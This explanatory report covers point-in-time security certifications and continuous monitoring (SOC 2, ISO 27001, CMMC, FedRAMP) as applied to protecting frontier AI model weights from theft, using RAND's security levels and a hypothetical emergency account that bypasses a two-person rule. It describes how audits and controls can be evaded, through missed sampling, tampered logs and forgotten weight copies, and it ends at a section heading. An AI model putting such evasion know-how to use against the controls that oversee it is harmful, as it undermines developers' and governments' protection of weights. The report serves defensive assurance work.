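# Point-in-time security certification and continuous assurance for AI developers

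## What is being protected, and what an outsider wants to know

A point-in-time security certification is an assessor's finding that an organisation's protections met a standard on a particular date or over a past period. Customers and regulators rely on it until the next assessment. Continuous assurance gives an outsider enough independent evidence to keep that finding current between assessments. Both ideas come from ordinary information security. They matter for the few companies that build the most capable AI models because a thief could steal such a company's main product as a set of files, and because foreign governments may one day depend on how well the company protects those files.

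### Why weights are worth a promise

The files being protected hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, explains that the weights are the product of everything costly about a model, from the computing to the training data. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than building one, and this gap matters more than the exact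 prices, which are two years old.

A developer cannot undo the copying of its model. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and nothing it does afterwards affects the copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot recall models they publish on purpose either, because anyone who has saved a file privately keeps it after hosting sites take it down. Removal deters casual users, but the developer cannot be sure that a correction will reach the private copies. Theft could do more harm than publication, since closed models are on average more capable than published ones, and a thief could remove the safeguards without the legal and commercial concerns that restrain a legitimate company. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, including Meta's language model, which leaked online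 in 2023.

Governments have their own reasons to want model weights guarded. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* gives an American reason, that stolen unreleased models could strengthen China's military and economy. Promising another government that developers will guard their weights makes sense mainly where the two governments have agreed on limits for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that if states agree on how anyone may use a powerful model, the state checking compliance has to know about every running copy. It would know this if security were strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre and that data centre were closely monitored. Because a stolen copy would run elsewhere, outside the agreement, Scher and Thiergart list protecting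 weights among the work that has to start early.

They also concede that an agreement may be unnecessary. If the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around weights, it could govern the most advanced development by domestic law, at least for a while. That approach would still depend heavily on weight security, but nobody abroad would need to verify it. Where an agreement does exist, the government making a promise may see the government receiving it as one of the most likely to steal the weights.

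### One developer and its two-person rule

A hypothetical developer keeps its weights on a restricted cluster, a group of servers that accept connections only from a few named machines. An employee who wants to read or copy the weights must file a request, and the cluster's software blocks access until a second authorised employee approves. Real developers use similar rules. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed two-party authorisation among its measures against theft by non-state attackers, along with limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

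A control is a single protective measure, such as the two-person rule, the network restriction or the guard at the data centre door. The developer's security posture is the state of all its controls at a given moment. For example, the two-person rule might be on, one software update overdue and the door locked. Posture changes whenever somebody changes a setting, so a description of it needs a date. An assessor is the person or body that compares the controls with a written standard and reports a finding.

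Much of an assessor's evidence is security telemetry, the machine-generated records of security events and settings. On this cluster, each request leaves a log entry with the time, the two approvers and the volume of data sent. Scanning tools also record the settings they find.

A compromise is an attacker's actual entry, theft or tampering. If an administrator switches off the two-person rule, the developer has a weak control, but no compromise has occurred until an attacker exploits it. An intruder might also compromise a model by altering it without stealing it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts both the unauthorised removal of weights and their deliberate malicious modification as a "critical safety incident".

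### How strong the protection has to be

Whether a two-person rule is enough depends on who is trying to get past it. RAND built its scale of five security levels on that idea. Its researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against.

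| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | An example of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Monitoring of weight copies across the network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage, approval by more than one person |
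| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so to reach SL3 the invented developer would need everything in SL1 and SL2, plus the rest of the SL3 list in addition to a two-person rule. SL4 includes compliance with the High standards of FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services.

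RAND presented these lists as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A statement that a developer "is at SL4" is therefore a judgement about attackers who keep their abilities secret. It covers only the strength of the protection, not how much confidence an audit supports. Other researchers proposed the four-step AI Assurance Levels in 2026 to rate that confidence.

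The published estimates of where leading developers stand come from outside observers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts them broadly at SL3, with a few SL4 measures at Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and caps outgoing data, although it enforces the cap in the network, while RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The essay relies on what companies disclose, and less public detail is available about OpenAI, so its estimate is a reasonable guess rather than the result of an inspection.

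Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic left protection against theft by state-level adversaries to a later, higher standard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed weight security as a common component. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

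The targets lie well above SL3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* concedes that the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness against theft and sabotage. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, puts even a minimal version at least several years away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The aim is for developers to be able to start operating at SL5 within six months of choosing to. A developer could then have the buildings and hardware for SL5 while operating at a lower level, so an outsider would need to know whether a claim refers to the facilities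 or to the level of operation.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind models, which are in documents, code and people's heads. Even perfect security on a cluster, including its approval rules, would not stop an engineer from passing some of them on in a short conversation.

### On the day, now, and stolen

A foreign government looking at the hypothetical developer might ask whether the controls met the standard on the day of the assessment, and whether they meet it now. It probably cares most about whether anyone has stolen anything. A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

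Suppose the assessor visits on 1 March. She reads the settings of the two-person rule, watches the cluster block a request that has only one approval, and pulls forty old requests from the log. Each has two approvers, so the developer passes. On the night of 20 March the cluster fails. To restore service, an engineer creates an emergency account that skips the second approval, then forgets to delete it. The certificate is still correct about 1 March, but the developer no longer meets the standard.

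On 2 April a colleague notices the account and deletes it. The controls meet the standard again, and a check the next morning would confirm this. But for thirteen days, anyone with that account's password could have copied the weights while acting alone. Deleting the account prevents further use of it but does not remove any copy already made.

A theft can also occur without a lapse in the rule. Two employees might collude, or an attacker might hold both approvers' credentials, and the log would still show the required two approvals. Or a research team might have left a second copy of the weights on a test server in January. The assessor could test the rule on the cluster every day without learning about that copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft and warns that strength against one class of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

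RAND's list for SL3 separates the two kinds of checking. It includes frequent integrity checks, which compare a system with a saved copy of its proper configuration and so help show whether the controls are in order now. It separately includes frequent compromise assessment, which looks for signs that an intruder has already been inside and which a developer can neglect even while running integrity checks every hour.

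Evidence that nobody has stolen anything is the hardest to obtain. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which RAND expects will make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. In the example, the first place to look would be the outgoing traffic between 20 March and 2 April. But an intruder may have edited the traffic log, and RAND calls for protecting such logs in hardware only at SL4. RAND adds that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed.

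A broken control does not prove a theft of weights either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models, and used models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took weights. For most of the time the path was open, the company did not know about the flaw, so even an honest report on its controls could have left it out.

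### Three intervals

How long a lapse stays hidden depends on who is looking and how often. The checking interval is the time between two tests of the same security control. The reporting interval is the time between two reports to an outsider. The independent review interval is the time between two reviews by someone the organisation does not control.

Suppose the developer now runs a script every hour that lists all accounts able to reach the weights without a second approval. The script would have caught the emergency account within an hour, instead of after thirteen days. If the developer reports to the foreign government once a quarter, that government may still wait up to three months to hear about a lapse. If the developer leaves the lapse out of its report, no outsider has a chance to find it until the assessor returns the following March, and the old logs may be gone by then.

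A regime can easily have a short interval for one activity and a long one for another, because the activities take such different amounts of effort. Rerunning a script takes almost none. A report takes staff time, and somebody has to decide what the company can safely disclose. An independent examination needs people whom both sides accept, and it gives them access to the systems that the developer is trying to close off. The checking interval therefore tends to shrink first. Continuous monitoring, which is frequent and mostly automated checking, usually by the organisation that runs the controls, can reduce that interval to minutes without giving the outsider any more information.

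Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also authorised the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an outside review.

A review may also cover less than the report it examines. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on the security of model weights, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a different part of the report. METR, which saw non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case in that part. A government relying on Anthropic's report alone would have missed this disagreement, and one that assumed METR had reviewed the whole report would have wrongly believed that the section on we ​​ights had been independently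 examined.

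## What a point-in-time certificate establishes

After the assessor's visit on 1 March, customers and governments have only her written finding to go on. How much they can learn from it depends on the standard she applied, the systems she looked at, the evidence she gathered and the dates the finding covers. Companies usually keep such documents confidential, but METR has published an auditor's report on its own systems, so readers can go through a real one part by part.

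### One auditor's report

METR's evaluations give it access to developers' secrets, sometimes including the existence of an unreleased model. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a SOC 2 report. Under SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an accounting firm examines the controls of a company that provides services to others. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that the result is an accountant's report, not a certificate, although people often speak of SOC 2 "certification".

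METR wrote the description of its system, chose which of the framework's criteria applied (security only) and identified the risks. The auditor, Insight Assurance, then gave an opinion on METR's description and on the design of its controls. The audit covered the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, but not developers' sandboxes, where staff try things out, or the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform.

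Insight Assurance concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. They would give "reasonable assurance" of security if they and Amazon's controls worked as intended on that date. This is a Type I report, which gives an opinion on design at a single date. The auditor signed it on 16 December, four and a half months after that date, and warned against applying its conclusions to later dates, because conditions change and people stop following procedures.

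A Type II report adds evidence that the controls worked. The auditor tests them over a past period, usually twelve months but anywhere from six to eighteen, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) notes that the report also describes each test and its result, so readers can see where a control failed. Like a Type I report, it generally covers a system that provides services, not the whole organisation.

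### ISO 27001 and the American defence scheme

Organisations can be certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation decides what to protect and how. The certificate can cover the whole organisation or only parts of it. In its rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, ISO (2024) cautions that controls may not always have their intended effect. An organisation could run a respectable management system and still have a two-person rule that doesn't work.

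The certificate runs on a three-year cycle. According to Secure Controls Framework's *What are ISO 27001 surveillance audit requirements?*, the certifier returns every year for a shorter surveillance audit, which covers a sample of controls, any known failures and changes in the organisation. The rule that the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) quotes is slightly looser, requiring one audit per calendar year, with the first no more than twelve months after certification. Read literally, it would let a certifier visit in January of one year and December of the next, almost two years apart. IAF has also allowed postponements in special circumstances.

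The US Defense Department has its own scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The department's contracting rule, *Subpart 204.75*, defines when a certification is "current". At Level 2, the middle level, the assessment must be less than three years old, the contractor's compliance must not have changed since, and a company official must have affirmed continuing compliance within the past year. A contractor that falls out of compliance in the second month after its assessment therefore no longer has a current status, even though the assessment is less than three years old.

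That is a better definition than an expiry date alone, but it depends on the contractor noticing the change and admitting it. Coalfire Federal's *Increased Risk During Annual Affirmations* (2026) explains that the official's signature falls under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Coalfire Federal also thinks few contractors have the internal processes to sign with confidence, though it is not a neutral source because it has services to sell them.

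A contractor can also hold a conditional status with known gaps. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, allows this at Level 2 if the contractor's score is at least 80% of the number of requirements and the gaps are all in the requirements with the lowest weight, with one exception for encryption. The contractor has 180 days to close the gaps.

| Scheme | What the finding covers | What follows before the next full assessment |
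|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of controls on one date | No set follow-up |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation over a past period, commonly 12 months | No set follow-up |
| ISO 27001 | Conformity of the management system | Surveillance audits on a sample of controls; full audit after three years |
| CMMC Level 2, outside assessor | Compliance with each security requirement | Yearly affirmation by the company; full assessment after three years |

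### What AI developers hold

Several leading developers have these credentials and publicly describe them as covering customer products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming tool Codex and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. The audit programmes it lists include SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. Anthropic says it has both types of SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. xAI's *Security* describes the company as SOC 2 Type II compliant and directs customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement to the details. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a CMMC status on its compliance page.

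OpenAI's public *Trust Portal* shows one SOC 2 report for January to June 2025 and the next for July 2025 to June 2026. The periods have no gap between them, which is good practice. But the second is twice as long, so a customer who relied on these reports would have waited about a year to learn of a control that failed in July 2025.

For the theft of weights, an audit's scope matters more than its dates. None of these descriptions names the storage where a developer keeps its weights or the clusters where researchers train new models. The audited systems probably hold some weights, because at least one working copy must be on the machines behind the API. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes all of the Claude API's processing as taking place inside a production environment that a SOC 2 Type II audit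 has covered, so an auditor may well have tested controls that happen to protect that copy. Copies of unreleased models may be on research systems that customers never use, and nothing in the public record suggests that these audits covered them.

A SOC 2 audit is meant to check whether a company met its commitments to the users of a service, who mostly care about their own data. A developer could meet all of those commitments and still leave its model weights vulnerable to a capable foreign intelligence service.

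The full reports would probably settle the question of scope, since each describes the system. But SOC 2 restricts its reports to readers who already understand the system, such as customers, business partners and some regulators, and a rival government would have trouble qualifying.

### From the certificate to the present

Suppose a foreign government does get to read the report. To conclude that the developer is secure today, it has to reason roughly as follows:

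1. The assessment covered the systems that matter.
2. The items the assessor tested were representative of the rest.
3. The evidence was true.
4. Nothing material has changed since.

C: Therefore, the controls meet the standard now.

Even this conclusion is only about the standard and doesn't show whether the standard would stop a particular attacker. RAND's security levels address that question, but SOC 2 does not.

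The first premise failed, or came close to failing, at Heartland Payment Systems, an American card payment processor. In April 2008 assessors found Heartland compliant with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. American prosecutors later dated the start of the attack to December 2007, when intruders exploited a flaw in a web page to enter the corporate network. So the attackers were already inside the company when it passed. They later reached the payment system and stole data on about 130 million cards. PCI DSS concentrates on the systems that handle card data and those connected to them, so the assessors may have had little reason to search the corporate network for intruders.

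CMMC has a category for machines that could hold sensitive information but are not supposed to. The test server with the forgotten copy of the weights would fit this category. At Level 2, the assessor reads the contractor's documentation on such machines and, if it is good enough, normally does not assess them further.

The second premise rests partly on arithmetic. *What is a SOC 2 Audit?*, by KirkpatrickPrice, a firm that performs these audits, describes fieldwork on a sample of days across the period. The hypothetical developer's emergency account existed for thirteen days. If an auditor picks 25 days at random from the year and inspects the account list for each, the chance of missing the lapse is about (352/365)^25, or 40%. The auditor would probably catch the lapse, but not reliably.

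Much depends on what she samples, though. If she draws old access requests from the log, as the assessor did on 1 March, she will never find the emergency account however many she draws, because people using that account did not file requests. Every request in the log would have two approvers, so even a representative sample would not reveal the problem.

A dispute from March 2026 bears on the third premise. Delve, an American start-up, sold software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In *Delve*, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver (2026) claimed that the company faked evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved whatever they received. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers who worked from a leaked spreadsheet. By the group's count, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were almost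 identical, down to the grammatical errors.

These remain allegations. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that Delve denied fabricating reports and that an employee later passed internal screenshots and videos to the accusers. Similar wording alone would not prove much, because auditors write their opinions to a common template. The claim that draft reports already contained the test procedures and conclusions is more serious because, if true, it means the auditor had tested nothing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the accusations with caution and warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could face liability. A customer would have had difficulty telling one of those reports from a sound one.

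CMMC has a partial defence against false evidence. The contractor must compute a hash (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file) for each file it shows the assessor, and keep the files for six years. Investigators can then use the hash to confirm that a file is the one the assessor saw, but not that its contents were true.

Target's chief executive said that the American retailer received its PCI DSS certification in September 2013. By November, attackers had entered its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and over the following weeks they took about 40 million card numbers. A control may have lapsed in those two months, as commonly happens between payment-card assessments, or the assessors may have missed a weakness. It is also possible that nothing changed inside Target and that the material change was the theft of the contractor's password. More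 frequent checking alone would not have been enough, because Target's security software raised alarms during the attack and staff did not act on them in time.

After the Heartland breach, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors, and a Visa executive maintained that no breached company had been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but if investigators can rule out compliance only after a breach, the certificate was not much use to the banks that relied on it beforehand.

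Even if each of the four premises is quite believable, the conclusion is noticeably less certain. For example, if a government gives each premise a 90% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. This is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent and the controls might be sound even if one premise fails.

### Why periodic audits are still worth having

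Automated checks should not replace the yearly visit, because an experienced assessor can learn things that no scanner records. She might ask the night engineer what he does when the cluster fails and the second approver is asleep. If he says he makes a temporary account, she has found the weakness behind the March lapse before the lapse occurs, and she can judge whether only he does this or the whole team does. She can also consider whether the standard makes sense for this company, which a script written to check the standard cannot do.

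An audit also exposes fewer secrets than a permanent feed of data. Under the Level 2 rules reprinted in CustomsMobile's *CMMC Level 2 certification assessment and affirmation requirements*, the contractor keeps its evidence files, while the government's database receives the results and the files' names and hashes. The Defense Department may later carry out its own assessment, whose results override the earlier status. This arrangement seems sensible for a developer that wants to prove something about its defences without disclosing them in detail, although even the file names could reveal something.

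A certificate also identifies who is responsible for the finding, which a green status on a dashboard does not. The CMMC record includes the name and business contact details of every assessor. When Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, it named both the certifier, Schellman, and the national board that accredits it. A customer who doubts the finding knows whom to complain to, and a careless certifier can lose its accreditation. The Delve affair, if the accusations are right, shows that these incentives can fail.

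Shared criteria also make two companies easier to compare, if their certificates have the same scope. For controls that change slowly, such as the walls of a data centre or the vetting of guards, a yearly assessment may be adequate.

### Audits that the law requires

On 7 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The requirement, in Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says each developer must hire an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.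 The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that the act contains rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

The audit covers security somewhat indirectly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists cybersecurity protections for model weights among ten topics that a developer must address in a published framework. The auditor would presumably check the developer against its own framework. If one company promises protection against criminal gangs and another against states, both could pass, and a reader who compared only the audit results would miss the difference.

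The act's penalties are modest, and developers may worry more about the published audit than about a fine. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

California and New York had passed similar laws earlier, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the RAISE Act, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) noted in July that neither requires an independent audit. Under those two laws, the public depends mainly on what developers report about themselves.

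The European Union addresses security more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to stating which kinds of attacker their protections should withstand, and to reviewing their safety and security framework at least every twelve months. They carry out that review themselves. The EU's AI Office can demand information and run its own evaluations, but the act doesn't require it to do so at regular intervals.

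## How continuous monitoring works in FedRAMP

Someone who relies on a certificate has to assume that nothing important has changed since the assessment. The US government has tried to replace this assumption with regular evidence for the cloud services its agencies buy. It does this through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 and rewrote its monitoring rules in the summer of 2026.

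Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider undergoes a security assessment whose results any federal agency can reuse. Each agency then decides for itself whether to use the service. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with the agency's decision, which is an authorisation to operate. Because agencies have to keep their decisions up to date, the provider must keep sending them information after the assessment.

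### The older routine

FedRAMP took its idea of continuous monitoring from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's 2011 guide, Special Publication 800-137, defines it as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. By "continuous", NIST means often enough to support those decisions, so an hourly check of login settings and a yearly check of a fence could both qualify.

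FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview* lists three goals for the older routine: a view into the provider's operations, control over changes, and proper handling of incidents. The actual duties described in FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* are narrower. Each month, the provider scans its operating systems, databases, web applications and settings, shares the results, and holds a meeting for its agency customers. It also shares a monthly "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and dates for fixing them. Once a year, an independent assessor examines the service and runs its own scans.

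A vulnerability scanner mostly compares the software on a machine with a public catalogue of known flaws. It would detect that one of the hypothetical developer's servers needed an update. It would miss the emergency account that skips the second approval unless somebody had set it to look for such accounts, because the account is not a software flaw.

FedRAMP has criticised the routine in similar terms, complaining that for most people involved, "continuous monitoring" had become synonymous with "vulnerability scans". In a June 2026 notice, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning "insufficient". FedRAMP also acknowledges in *Collaborative ConMon* that it lacked the capacity to actively follow the monitoring of every service certified under the older rules, which left the work to the agencies. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026),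 most providers were not properly following incident reporting procedures.

FedRAMP may have exaggerated somewhat, because it was promoting a new system when it wrote most of this. But it was criticising its own programme, and the remark about incident reports is embarrassing enough to be believable. Its proposal for enforcing the older routine was also rather lenient. A provider would have lost its certification only on the fifth failure within twelve months to hold the monthly meeting or share its scans.

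### Checks under the 2026 rules

FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. They apply to two types of certification: Rev5, the older type, and 20x, which FedRAMP introduced in 2025 and prefers. Services also fall into classes according to the security they provide. Class B was formerly called Low, Class C Moderate and Class D High. (Class A is a transitional class for providers that plan to move up.)

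Key Security Indicators describe outcomes that a 20x provider's service should achieve. The provider has to show that its measures exist and that they work, which FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) treats as separate tasks. Verifying a firewall means confirming that its rules are in place, while validating it means confirming that it blocks traffic. For the two-person rule, the developer would verify that the setting is on, then validate it by sending a request with one approval and confirming that the cluster rejects it. Validation is more useful here because a request from the emergency account would go through even with the setting on.

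During the 20x pilot, providers had to complete the automated part of this work at least every seven days at the Low level and every three days at Moderate. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) keeps both intervals for 20x. Under the pilot rules, High services were expected to have more frequent checks, but the final rules set no interval for them.

| Activity | Class B | Class C | Class D |
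|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks, 20x | 7 days | 3 days | No figure set |
| Automated checks, Rev5 | 1 month (recommended) | 1 month | 1 month |
| Checks of things likely to drift (recommended) | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Checks of people and procedures | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Report on vulnerabilities | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Ongoing Certification Report | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
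| Independent assessment | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Drift is when a system gradually departs from its intended state, for example because engineers make small changes that nobody reverses. The rules on drift use "should", while the rules on automated checks mostly use "must", so a provider with a good reason could do less about drift. FedRAMP also recommends checking samples of similar machines more often, as often as once a day in Class D, which partly fills the gap in the first row.

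These rules define "vulnerability" broadly enough to include a provider's out-of-date written description of a control and a failure of the checking process itself, as well as known flaws in software.

A developer whose account-listing script crashed on Monday would therefore have to fix and report the crash, even if every account was in order. Any scheme for protecting model weights should include this rule, because outsiders can't distinguish a check that has silently stopped running from one that finds nothing wrong.

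Most of the new duties are still being phased in. Providers may already adopt the vulnerability rules, including the three-day and seven-day checks, and must follow them from 7 December 2026. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. FedRAMP originally planned to start in June 2027 but chose an earlier date after a directive from CISA, the agency that oversees the security of civilian government networks. As it phases out Rev5, FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, although existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

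### Notices of change

Under the older rules, providers had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) replaces this with duties that depend on the kind of change.

Transformative changes are rare and could alter the risk of using the service, such as moving large amounts of agency data to another data centre or training an AI model on it. The provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must report within five business days of finishing the change, and again within five business days of checking the result. For adaptive changes, which are smaller but not routine, the provider needs to give only one notice, within 10 business days after the work. FedRAMP's examples include adding a model to an AI service that agencies already use, if the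 change does not expose their data to new services.

Providers don't have to notify agencies of routine changes, such as patches, new access tokens and updates to firewall rules, and agencies wouldn't want an email about each one. But a mistake in a firewall rule can open a path to the weights just as a badly planned migration can. Agencies depend on the provider's automated checks to catch ordinary mistakes like this, because they get no notice of the change.

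In an emergency, the provider may make even a transformative change first and send the notices afterwards. This is sensible, since a provider shouldn't have to wait six weeks to repair a failed cluster. But agencies may then know least about a service during emergencies, when engineers are taking shortcuts.

The quarterly rules and the rules on notices of change took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026. Both apply to existing 20x services from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment begins. Quarterly reports become mandatory for existing Rev5 services on 2 April 2027, with a grace period until 1 October.

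### One failed control

Suppose that the hypothetical developer sells its model to federal agencies as a Class C service under 20x, and that the cluster with the two-person rule also stores the agencies' data. On the night of 20 March 2027, an engineer creates the emergency account and forgets it.

The developer checks the cluster every three days, so it finds the account by 23 March if somebody has written a check for accounts that skip the second approval. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends that a Class C provider evaluate each finding within five days, in this case by 28 March. The developer has to judge whether an attacker could probably exploit the account and whether the account is reachable from the internet. It also rates the possible effect on agencies from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). It decides that the account is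 exploitable but not reachable from the internet, and rates it N4 because misuse could disrupt several agencies. FedRAMP then recommends reducing the danger within eight days, by 5 April.

If the provider took the maximum time at every step, the account could remain for 16 days. In the original story it lasted 13 days, with nobody looking for it. FedRAMP stresses that providers should be much faster than these maximums, and a competent team would presumably delete the account within minutes of seeing it. The three-day checking interval therefore probably matters more in practice than the deadlines that follow it.

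The agencies learn about the account from the developer's next monthly report, which gives a tracking number, when and how the developer found the problem, its rating and the state of the repair. FedRAMP recommends that Class C providers also offer this history in a form that agencies' software can collect, updated every 14 days. FedRAMP advises agencies to concentrate on vulnerabilities rated above N2 that are overdue or that the provider has decided to accept. The deleted account is neither, so an agency official who follows dozens of cloud services may reasonably never see the entry.

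The next quarterly report may not mention the account. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires this Ongoing Certification Report to summarise changes to the service's certification data, planned changes, transformative changes and accepted vulnerabilities. Accepted vulnerabilities are those the provider will not fully deal with within 192 days. The provider must also list reportable incidents in the report or attest that there were none. Class C and D providers must hold a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask about the report, and an official who had noticed the monthly entry could raise it there.

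The independent assessor may not arrive until the following winter. This control is therefore checked every three days, reported in detail every month and in summary every three months, and independently reviewed once a year. FedRAMP's early draft, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, would have required a new assessment every nine months at the Moderate level. The final rules kept the three-day checks but require yearly assessments for everyone.

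### If somebody used the account

The timetable is much tighter if an intruder used the account to read an agency's data, which is a reportable incident. If the incident is rated N3 or higher, FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives a Class C provider one hour to send a first report and requires updates every six hours after that. An incident that the provider has not promptly rated counts as N5, so providers have no reason to delay the rating. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a Class D provider must send the first report within 15 minutes, whereas the older rules allowed an hour for every incident.

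The reporting clock starts only when the provider identifies an incident. If nobody notices an intruder for six months, the provider files no report during that time and can truthfully attest each quarter that it knows of no incidents.

These rules are also poorly suited to protecting model weights because the ratings measure harm to federal agencies, and a reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If an intruder copied the weights but left the agencies' data alone, the agencies would not be harmed by that definition. The developer might rate the emergency account N2, which has a recommended response time of 128 days, and might have no duty under these rules to report the theft. A scheme for protecting weights could use FedRAMP's timetable but would need a different scale of harm.

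### Why assessors examine the checks

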